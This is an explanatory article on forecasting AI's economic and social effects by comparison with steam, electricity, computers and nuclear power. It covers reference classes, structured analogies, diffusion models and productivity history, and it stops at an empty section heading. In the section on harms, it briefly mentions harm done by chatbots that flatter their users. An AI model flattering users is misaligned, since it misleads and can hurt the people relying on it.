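# Forecasting the effects of AI by comparison with earlier technologies

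## What a forecast by comparison is

Forecasting by comparison means estimating what a new technology will do from the record of an earlier one. For artificial intelligence (AI), the earlier technology is usually steam power, electricity, the computer, software or nuclear energy. A forecaster finds out how long that technology took to spread, how much it added to output, who came to control it or what damage it did, and uses some part of the answer as a first estimate for AI.

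The method has produced very different forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that could match people across most mental work, also describes the opposing view that the slow spread of past technologies may be no guide to systems that can speed up their own integration into the economy.

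### General-purpose technologies

Most of the technologies that forecasters pick belong to a small group called general-purpose technologies. In *General-Purpose Technologies*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) argued that a few technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth, and gave the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors (the basis of computer chips) as examples. They defined a general-purpose technology by three features. It is pervasive, meaning that firms in many sectors have a use for it. It has the potential to keep improving for a long time. And it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes invention more rewarding in the sectors that use it.

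The last of these marks is the least obvious and matters most for forecasting. An electric motor small enough to sit on a single machine lets a toolmaker redesign the machine around it. Better machines increase demand for motors, which gives motor makers a reason to improve the motor again. This loop can also stall, because the toolmaker will not pay for a redesign until the motors are good enough, and the motor maker sees little demand until the redesigned machines exist. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary market dealings between the two sides may produce too little innovation, too late.

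Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes a general-purpose technology as one that has many uses, raises productivity throughout the economy and often brings a new method of invention. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, counts AI as one and notes that electricity's greatest benefits came through productivity gains in the industries that used it, well beyond the electricity industry. If AI is similar, the revenue of AI companies is a poor measure of what AI does for the economy.

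Putting AI in this group is not enough to forecast its effects. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called AI a general-purpose technology like electricity, but also listed ways it differs from most earlier technologies. One was that an intelligent system takes its own actions, which people cannot fully predict.

### From invention to diffusion

To say how long electricity took, a forecaster must first choose a start and an end point. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use the technology. *Diffusion* is the process by which adoption and intensity of use (how much adopters use the technology) rise across a society.

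In a World Bank talk that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrated the sequence with software. The language model is the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation, and the early adopters are individuals who build simple apps with the editor. He called the last stage "adaptation" and gave extreme personalisation as the example, which presumably means software made to suit each user.

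Another word, deployment, causes much of the confusion in this field. It means making a capability available to users, whether or not they use it. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that deployment is not diffusion. Their best example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. For almost a year it had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI changed the product by releasing GPT-5, which chose between models automatically.

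Home computers and internet access spread slowly in the 1990s. Households waited for computer prices to fall, and then for faster connections and more websites, and many people had learned to use the internet at work before they paid for it at home. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once. This removes the delay in deployment but not the later delays, so a forecaster who compares the number of ChatGPT accounts with the number of factories that ran on electric motors is comparing two different stages. Those who expect slow change make the same objection in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They argue that the comparison should use deep integration into the economy, which user sign-ups do not measure.

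Diffusion tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt a technology at first, while it is expensive and unfamiliar. Adoption speeds up as prices fall and users learn from one another, then slows when the remaining people have little use for it. The early part of the curve looks much the same whether adoption eventually levels off at a tenth of the population or at nearly all of it, so fast early growth is weak evidence of the final level.

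After a technology is adopted, there is a further delay before productivity rises. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. The usual explanation is that a technology needs complementary investment in training, reorganisation, equipment and new processes before it raises productivity. Firms bear these costs before they see the gains, so national productivity can stay flat for years while adoption rises. A forecaster who uses the lag from an earlier technology therefore has to specify whether it is the lag before adoption or the lag between adoption and productivity gains.

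### The parts of the forecast

Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning since Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes its basic form. We compare a source, which we know about, with a target, which we want to know about. The two share some known features and differ in others. The source has another feature, and we infer that the target plausibly has it too.

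A forecaster who works by comparison takes a quantity from a past technology, gives a reason why it should carry over to the new one, and adjusts it for the differences between the two. Suppose someone forecasts that AI will take decades to raise output across the economy, because electricity did. The quantity is the time from first commercial use to a visible rise in productivity, not the size of that rise. The reason is that factories had to reorganise before electricity raised their productivity, and firms that use AI will have to reorganise too. The adjustment is the time the forecaster subtracts because AI spreads over an internet that already exists, whereas generators and wires had to be built for electricity.

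Many comparisons in public debate only name a past case. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) complain that people who liken AI to the printing press, steam or electricity rarely specify which property AI is supposed to share with them. "AI is the new printing press" could be a claim about the scale on which information spreads, the disruption of established authorities on knowledge, or the speed of cultural change. A forecaster could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

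The strength of the forecast depends mainly on the reason, and a long list of similarities cannot replace it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures, since they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. John Stuart Mill later gave the argument little credit because people knew almost nothing about the properties that might matter. The philosopher Mary Hesse addressed this worry by requiring that the feature carried over have a causal connection to the features the two cases share. The electricity forecast appears to meet this condition, since the need to reorganise caused the delay.

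Hesse's condition is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His prediction was correct, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But Franklin could follow his list with "Let the experiment be made." Forecasters can't test a claim about the next thirty years of AI before committing to it, so they need a causal reason more than Franklin did.

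### One analogy or many cases

A reference class is a set of past cases whose spread of outcomes serves as the starting estimate for a new case. It is meant to show how much outcomes vary between cases, which a single past case can't show because it gives only one figure.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of forecasting by comparison from a failure of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of work, he asked each member how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team, which the expert rated slightly below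 average, finished eight years later.

The members had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view, reasoning from their own plan and their progress so far. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic. A forecaster taking the outside view starts with the statistics of similar cases, then adjusts for the details of the case at hand. To guess the height of a woman in New York, for example, one starts from the average for women in the city, and raises the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

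For AI, the inside view starts from what current systems can do and how fast they improve, and the outside view starts from steam, electricity and computing. Kahneman's cautions about his own story apply here too. He called the accuracy of the expert's figures a fluke, and he claimed only that the outside view gives a rough idea of the right range "if the reference class is properly chosen".

The class is also very small. Kahneman's expert could think of quite a few teams that had tried the same job, but the standard list of general-purpose technologies before AI has only three. Even if AI comes from the same pool as these three, so that its adoption lag is equally likely to rank shortest, second, third or longest among the four, there is a one in two chance that it falls outside the range of the earlier three. With nineteen past cases, the chance would be one in ten. A forecaster who treats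 the shortest and longest of three lags as the limits for AI is therefore far too confident.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described an analogy as "like a reference class but with lower standards", in that the cases can be few and the similarities weak. He objected that people called loose analogies and plain intuitions "the outside view", which gave them the credibility that reference classes had earned. Most comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are analogies by his standard. They can still be worth making, and several that point the same way are stronger than one, but Kahneman's evidence for reference classes does not extend to them.

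### Four different questions

A comparison can address how fast AI spreads, how much it raises output, who controls it, or what harm it does. A technology that is a good guide to one of these questions may be a bad guide to another. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) therefore compares AI with nuclear technology for risk, the Industrial Revolution for economic transformation, and fifty years of computing for continuity. A single technology can also have different effects in different settings. As Qadri and colleagues point out, the telegraph made news travel faster, and in commodity markets it also reorganised trading and gave rise to modern financial speculation.

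A comparison can be right about the speed of change but wrong about output, most clearly if AI becomes able to do most human work. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) draws the usual lesson that general-purpose technologies transform societies gradually and unevenly. But if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, he argues, the closest parallels are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Electricity might then be a fair guide to AI's early years in offices and factories but a very poor guide to the eventual size of the change.

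Harm is probably the hardest of the four to carry over. Even the best-known case, the First Industrial Revolution, is disputed. Crafts found that it is not a template for a general-purpose technology that badly damages workers' living standards. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a technology's social effects are less predictable than its capabilities. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. They also say that a reader can coherently accept their case for slow economic change without accepting their case that people can keep AI under control, or the reverse.

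A comparison between AI and electricity can hold for speed but fail for control. Firms had to rearrange their work around electric power and must now do the same for AI, which is a reason to use electricity's record to forecast AI's speed. Forecasters can disagree about the size of the adjustment, but the mechanism is plausibly the same.

The historical record suggests that control of AI would take the form of a public utility. A second set of wires down the same street is wasteful, so governments commonly left distribution to a local monopoly, which they either owned or regulated by setting its prices and requiring it to serve everyone. AI has not followed this pattern so far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts five companies in control of the leading general models and attributes this to the cost of computing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a 2023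 finding that nearly every AI start-up and research lab depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for both computing power and access to customers. These companies serve much of the world from their data centres, without needing a town council's permission to run wires.

Governments could still choose the utility model. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes public AI utilities, in which a public body would allocate computing capacity much as a grid operator manages power. That is a recommendation, and the history of electricity does not make its adoption likely. Qadri and colleagues distinguish effects that follow from how a technology works from effects that depend on institutions and choices. The printing press inevitably made identical copies possible, but it split the Catholic Church only with the help of vernacular translations and protection by local princes.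 Universal access to electricity was the second kind of effect because it came from laws, so predicting universal access to AI means predicting what legislatures will do.

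## Choosing the earlier technologies to compare with

Once forecasters have chosen a question, such as how fast AI will spread, they must decide which earlier technologies to compare AI with. Their choice can change the answer by decades, and they can't make it from the historical record alone.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes. A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers, who tend to die early, and to the class of marathon runners, who tend to live long. An insurer may have perfect statistics on both classes and still not know which to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The class of fifty-year-old smokers who run marathons is a closer match, but it has too few members for their average lifespan to be a reliable guide.

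AI raises the same problem. Suppose we want to forecast how many years it will take, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, for half of American firms to rebuild a main part of their work around AI.

If AI is a general-purpose technology, the usual comparison is electricity. The United States electrified between roughly 1880 and 1950, so the midpoint came about 35 years in. If AI followed the same timeline starting in 2022, the midpoint of its adoption would come around 2057.

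If AI belongs with software products, the wait is much shorter, because firms already own the computers and a supplier can deliver a new program to all of them overnight. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful program takes seven years to reach half of the firms that will ever use it. AI would then reach that point in 2029.

If AI is classed with heavily regulated energy technologies, the comparison is with nuclear power, whose share of the world's electricity levelled off below a fifth. AI might then never be used by half of firms, so there may be no date to forecast.

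It is more useful to ask why each technology spread at the pace it did than to average 2029, 2057 and never, which would be meaningless. Factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity, nuclear plants needed licences, and software suppliers mostly needed customers. Uses of AI face different mixtures of these delays. A marketing department can start drafting advertisements with a chatbot immediately, but a hospital that wants AI to read scans without a radiologist probably needs a regulator's approval, new procedures and an insurer willing to cover the mistakes. The national figure therefore depends on how much of the economy faces delays like the hospital's.

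### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) doubted that AI belongs with steam and electricity. They thought that calling it a "general purpose technology" was premature and probably wrong. They proposed that AI is instead a "large technical system", an infrastructure whose parts have to develop together, as in a telephone network. AI's parts include algorithms, computing hardware and data.

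Some of their evidence is out of date because it comes from before ChatGPT. They argued that AI had many uses but was not widely used, and cited a US Census Bureau survey in which only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning in 2017. In 2019, AI jobs made up at most 2.4% of job postings in any American sector.

Vannuccini and Prytkova's conceptual objections have held up better. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described a loop between one technology and its users, but Vannuccini and Prytkova describe a more complicated process for AI. Makers of self-driving cars want more accurate algorithms and chips that use less battery power, while drug companies want algorithms they can explain and medical data they can lawfully use. Slow progress in algorithms, chips or data can delay progress in the others. AI also contributes directly to invention, for example by searching for promising drugs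 and materials, whereas an electric motor only makes invention more rewarding.

They also apply a test of uniqueness, which requires a general-purpose technology to have no close substitutes. AI fails because people or ordinary software could often do the same work, though more slowly or less precisely. This test seems too strict. Factories could run on steam or water power before electricity, so the electric motor would fail it too.

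The dispute changes which history a forecaster should study. Someone who treats AI as a general-purpose technology would study how factories adopted the electric motor, while someone who treats it as a large technical system would study how companies built the power grid and which component delayed the rest. Both are part of the history of electricity, but their timelines differ.

### Winners picked after the fact

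Vannuccini and Prytkova also list the technologies that researchers have proposed as general-purpose, including electric dynamos, information technology, a technique for recombining DNA, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. Two studies made the case for nanotechnology in 2014. Another made it for 3D printing in 2018, though few historians would consider 3D printing as important as steam power.

Standard lists of general-purpose technologies leave out candidates that failed, because their compilers choose entries after seeing which technologies succeeded. This creates survivorship bias. A forecaster who uses such a list to estimate how much general-purpose technologies raised output gets the average for the successes, and then applies it to AI, whose success is still uncertain.

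A better class would contain the technologies that looked, early in their commercial lives, the way AI looks now. It would include disappointments, so the average effect would fall and the spread of outcomes would widen. The forecaster may leave out a disappointment only for a reason that people could have seen before it disappointed. One such reason is a small number of users. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and home 3D printers never came close to that. So the many inventions that failed to find a mass market are poor guides to AI's future, although those that found one and then had little effect remain relevant.

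### Structured analogies

People left to themselves choose comparisons badly. They pick cases that are recent, easy to recall or only superficially similar, and the first case they think of can keep its hold on them even after someone shows them a better one. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure meant to discipline the choice. It works as follows:

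1. Experts read a description of the situation to forecast and list as many similar past cases as they can.
2. They note how each case resembles the new situation and how it differs, and rate the overall similarity.
3. They record how each case turned out and match that outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation.
4. An administrator turns the answers into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of each expert's top-rated case.

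When the forecast is a number, the administrator can take an average that gives more weight to more similar cases, as the textbook notes *Chapter 6 Judgmental forecasts* suggest. Calculating the result mechanically stops experts from overruling their own cases when they dislike the forecast those cases imply.

Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts were no more accurate when they worked together.

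Experts with that much relevant experience may have been better forecasters anyway, so the 60% figure doesn't show how much the procedure would help anyone else. Choosing among a few possible decisions in a dispute is also a much smaller task than forecasting a technology over thirty years.

A later test found a smaller benefit. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The experts forecast numbers, such as the percentage of eligible students who would buy a laptop. Twenty of them used a looser version of structured analogies, in which they made the final forecast themselves. Their forecasts improved on unaided judgment by 8.4% on average. They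 recalled only about one analogy each, and those who recalled two or three seemed to do better.

Group methods did best. Ten experts who revised their forecasts after seeing anonymous feedback from the group improved on unaided judgment by 27%. Five experts who met over dinner, compared analogies and debated until they reached a consensus improved on it by 54.4%. The dinner group's result contradicts Green and Armstrong's finding on collaboration, but it comes from a single group of five. Since that group also used analogies, its success can't be attributed to discussion alone.

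### Forecasting sales from older products

The test closest to forecasting a technology's spread comes from consumer electronics. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, used the Bass model, a standard equation for how a new product spreads. Some buyers in the model act on their own and others imitate earlier buyers. If *m* is the number of people who will eventually buy and *Y* is the number who have bought so far, then the rate of new purchases is

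d*Y*/d*t* = *p*(*m* − *Y*) + *q*(*Y*/*m*)(*m* − *Y*)

Here *m* − *Y* is the number of people still to buy. The coefficient *p* measures how readily they buy unprompted, and *q* measures how strongly they respond to the share who have already bought. A product that has not gone on sale has no sales data, so a forecaster uses values of *p* and *q* estimated from older products.

Goodwin and colleagues used the values from 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, such as video recorders and cordless phones, to forecast yearly sales of 21 later products, including DVD players and smartphones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's mean annual sales.

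| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best older product, known only afterwards | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53.4% |
| Regression on the products' characteristics | 53.8% |
| The single most similar product | 64.9% |
| One older product picked at random | 69.3% |
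| Published averages for consumer electronics, from two studies | 69.0% and 103.1% |

Even the best older product, chosen with hindsight, gave forecasts with an error of 30%. Without hindsight, using the most similar product, judged on 13 characteristics including price, portability and launch date, was not significantly better than using one drawn at random. Averaging several products improved forecasts more than choosing one carefully, and most of the gain came from the first five or six.

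This is a problem for anyone who forecasts AI's effects by comparing it only with electricity. It is also hard to act on, because going beyond the three standard general-purpose technologies means adding railways, telephones or the internet, some of which are less similar to AI.

The newer products also spread faster than the older ones. The regression method underestimated *q* by 0.26 on average. If *p* is 0.02, raising *q* by that amount, from 0.4 to 0.66, cuts the time it takes for half of the eventual buyers to buy from about 7.4 years to about 5.2. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and mention other researchers' view that prices now fall faster. A forecaster who expects AI to spread faster than electricity did can fairly cite this result, though it concerns household gadgets and not the reorganisation of firms.

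A product's broad category turned out to be a poor guide. In a separate set of 54 products, ranging from farm machinery to medical equipment, Goodwin and colleagues found no significant difference in *p* or *q* between product groups after allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record. If the same is true of larger technologies, classifying AI as "software" or "a general-purpose technology" may be less useful for forecasting how fast it will spread than the heated arguments over these labels suggest.

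The test was easier than a real forecast in two respects. Goodwin and colleagues estimated the eventual size of each market from its actual sales, whereas nobody knows how large the market for AI will become. They also dropped older products with fewer than five years of sales figures, which they acknowledge can bias the sample towards successes. Even so, the same three researchers recommended building forecasts around formal models rather than unstructured judgment in a later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014).

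### What to compare

If overall similarity is a weak guide, a forecaster needs a better way to compare two technologies. In his textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making*, Joseph Martino advised comparing the past and present cases on nine dimensions: technological, economic, managerial, political, social, cultural, intellectual, religious and ethical, and ecological.

For electricity and AI, the technological dimension covers what each replaced and what other equipment it needed. The economic dimension covers costs and who paid them, and the managerial dimension covers whether managers knew how to organise the work. Most comparisons of the two consider only these three dimensions. The political dimension covers the people with the power to help or block the technology, and the social and cultural dimensions cover how people live and what they value. The remaining three cover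 the ideas of influential thinkers, moral objections and effects on the natural environment.

Going through the whole list reveals differences that an engineer or economist might miss. Few people thought it immoral to run a lathe on electricity, but many object to AI deciding who gets a loan or a prison sentence. Such objections could slow the adoption of AI in courts and banks even where it works well.

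Martino's checklist doesn't specify how much weight to give each of its nine dimensions. Goodwin and colleagues had the same problem with their 13 characteristics. Their regressions showed that some characteristics, such as the number of days an average earner had to work to afford a product, helped explain how it spread. They suspected that irrelevant characteristics had cancelled out this benefit when they scored similarity across the whole list. If a forecaster gives all nine dimensions equal weight, the irrelevant ones may likewise obscure the two or three that matter.

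Qadri and colleagues offer a more selective method. Before comparing two technologies, they specify the site where each one acts, the logic by which it organises things there, and the mechanism that carries out that logic. A library's card catalogue and a search engine both act at the site where people look for information, and both follow the logic of pointing the reader to a source, but they use different mechanisms. A chatbot acts at the same site but follows a different logic, because it composes an answer from statistical patterns in its training data. The search engine's history might therefore help to forecast how quickly people change where they look things up, but it is a poor guide to whether they will still see who wrote what they read.

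Qadri and colleagues designed the framework for cultural effects and illustrate it with examples, but they don't test whether it makes forecasts more accurate. It can still make an economic comparison more precise. In an electrified factory, the site was the shop floor, the logic was to power each machine separately, and the mechanism was a small motor. Anyone who expects an insurance office to take as long to adapt as a factory did should be able to say what in the office corresponds to rearranging the machines. The comparison is somewhat useful if the office has to redesign how claims move between departments, but much of the factory's delay does not apply if staff can use AI without such a reorganization.

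### Illustrations and evidence

Many of the comparisons people make for AI cannot be used to forecast its spread. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's LawAI review of how analogies shape AI policy, lists 55 comparisons, including a brain, an alien, an evolutionary process, a slave, a judge, a weapon and a pollutant. A few, such as "the new electricity", refer to a technology with dates and adoption figures that a forecast could use, but most do not.

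Analogies can still have a large influence on law and politics. In copyright suits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Their opponents compared the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest that training is lawful. Maas reports that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms similarly influenced early debates about nanotechnology. He thinks an analogy can be more or less suitable for a purpose but not really wrong. That is reasonable for a metaphor in a policy debate, but a forecast that half of firms will use AI by 2029 can be wrong.

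Some critics think that people who argue about AI's dangers should largely give up analogies. They accept that an analogy can explain an idea, but say it becomes evidence only when someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way. One popular comparison likens training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but still maul its keeper as an adult. People also raise golden retrievers, a comparison that suggests the opposite conclusion. The chimpanzee comparison illustrates how a well-raised AI could become dangerous, but gives no reason to think this is likely.

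Defenders reply that forecasters cannot avoid analogies. Nobody has a detailed theory of AI systems that do not exist yet, so even a forecaster who claims only to extend current trends is relying on comparisons, and unstated comparisons are harder to challenge. They add that listing differences between AI and a chimpanzee does not refute the analogy, since any two things differ in countless ways and these two need to be alike only in the respect that the argument depends on.

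The defenders are probably right that forecasters need comparisons, but the complaint about selection applies fully to economic forecasts. Forecasters can cite electricity if they expect slow change or the smartphone if they expect fast change, and call either choice a lesson from history. One defender suggested pairing every analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between the two. A stricter method for numerical forecasts would be to write down the rule for including cases before looking up how they turned out. The rule might be to include every technology that engineers and investors expected, early in its commercial life, to transform most industries. The forecaster would then have to count nuclear power and 3D printing along with electricity, regardless of how they affect the average.

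## Measuring how long earlier technologies took to spread and pay off

A forecaster needs to know how long people and firms took to adopt each comparison technology and how long it took to raise productivity. Economic historians have estimated both for steam, factory electricity and computers. Their estimates vary a great deal depending on what they count and which year they start from.

### The logistic curve

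The standard formula for an S-shaped rise in adoption is the logistic curve:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *A*(*t*) is the share of people or firms using the technology in year *t*, and *K* is the ceiling at which adoption levels off. Adoption reaches half the ceiling in year *t*₀, and *r* sets how fast it spreads. As *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains, growth is almost exponential at first, at rate *r*, and slows as adoption approaches *K*. The curve is the Bass model with *p* set to zero and *r* in place of *q*, so all adoption comes from imitating earlier adopters.

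The formula gives the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Adoption reaches 10% when exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)) equals 9, which is ln 9/*r* years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% when the same term equals 1/9, which is ln 9/*r* years after the midpoint. The rise therefore takes 2 ln 9/*r*, or about 4.39/*r*, years. This is about 29 years if *r* is 0.15 and about 10 years if *r* is 0.44.

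*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors made up 25% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1909 and 78% in 1929. If the share followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, these figures imply a growth rate *r* of about 0.12 per year and a rise from 10% to 90% in about 37 years.

Early growth is a poor guide to a technology's ceiling. Suppose two technologies both have an *r* of 0.44. One has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its midpoint in year 10, while the other has a ceiling of 30% and reaches its midpoint in year 7.5. In year 2 their adoption rates are 2.6% and 2.4%, too close to distinguish in a survey. By year 15 the rates are 81% and 29%.

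The logistic curve also describes only the number of adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the curve when their spread is measured by intensity of use. One likely reason is that intensity has no obvious ceiling. For example, a household gets electricity once but can keep buying appliances for decades.

### Steam

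James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. Steam supplied 90% of the total by 1870, though mining and cotton mills still used almost half of it.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam power added to British productivity. He used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker by cause. One part is capital deepening, the gain from giving each worker more equipment. For steam engines, this equals the growth in steam power per worker multiplied by the engines' share of national income. The other part is the gain from steam power becoming cheaper to supply, which Crafts valued by how much it saved users. He calculated the contribution of railways separately and added it to that of steam engines.

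Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Steam power per worker grew quickly, by 3.9% a year, but income from the engines was only about 0.4% of national income, and multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 points. For the same reason, rapid growth in any new technology adds little to national output until the technology is a sizeable part of the economy.

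Steam's contribution peaked at 0.38 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870. More than two-thirds of that came from railways, which steam had made possible, and less than a third from engines in mills and mines.

Steam's long delay was largely an engineering problem. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines used much less coal but needed stronger boilers, and they became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s. The yearly cost fell to £8 by 1870. Mill owners therefore had good reason to keep their waterwheels, so not all of steam's delay supports the forecast that AI will take decades because firms are slow to reorganise.

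Crafts did not estimate how fast Britain would have grown without steam, which would require knowing what people would have invested in instead. He also left out spillovers, such as the gains from factories clustering in towns once they no longer needed a river. He thought these came mostly after 1850, so including them would make steam's benefits appear to arrive even later.

### Factory electrification

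In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

American manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft serving one group of machines. Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was worth less than 1% of total costs.

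The large gains came from "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space that shafts and belts had filled. A breakdown stopped only one machine. Manufacturers often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers, although these figures came from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings.

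Engineers were debating unit drive in the 1890s, but it became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers were still designing machines for belts. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and factory owners did not want to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. In 1926, a General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses.

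The economic historian Paul David made the slow spread of electricity famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he pointed out that two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery. An observer in 1900 would have found very little effect of electricity on national productivity.

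The effect seemed to arrive suddenly in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright attribute the surge to both electrification and a change in the labour market. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a stronger reason to reorganise, hire carefully and keep the people they had trained. A forecaster who attributes the whole surge to electricity will expect too much from AI, and may also misjudge the timing, because electrification might have paid off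 more slowly without the rise in wages.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), American total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

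Economists offered three explanations for the Solow paradox. Some thought the statistics were missing real gains. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, which were still a small part of the economy's equipment. David argued that the gains were coming but would need new skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which usually take decades to develop.

American productivity growth then rose sharply in the late 1990s. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used growth accounting to estimate how much of the rise came from information technology (computers, software and communications equipment). The table adapts their estimates as reported in Crafts's paper on steam.

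| Percentage points a year, US businesses outside farming | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From investment in information technology | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From greater efficiency in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Information technology accounts for all of the acceleration, since the contribution of everything else hardly changed. About 40% of the acceleration came from making the equipment more efficiently, a gain that a country importing its computers would have largely missed.

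These figures only weakly support David's explanation. If reorganised offices had become much more productive, the gain should have appeared mostly as higher total factor productivity outside the technology sector. Growth in that component fell from 0.61 points a year in the early 1990s to 0.47 in the late 1990s. Other changes may have hidden the gain, or it may have come later. Still, the late-1990s surge looks more like the result of heavy investment in rapidly improving equipment than a repeat of the 1920s.

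The table also makes the original paradox less puzzling. Even in 1974–90, information technology added 0.68 points a year, well above steam's best of 0.38. Part of the difference is that the American statistics adjust computer prices for quality, while the steam figures do not. Crafts's rough correction would remove almost 0.2 points, but computers would still be ahead. He had already argued in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers, and sooner.

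### The productivity J-curve

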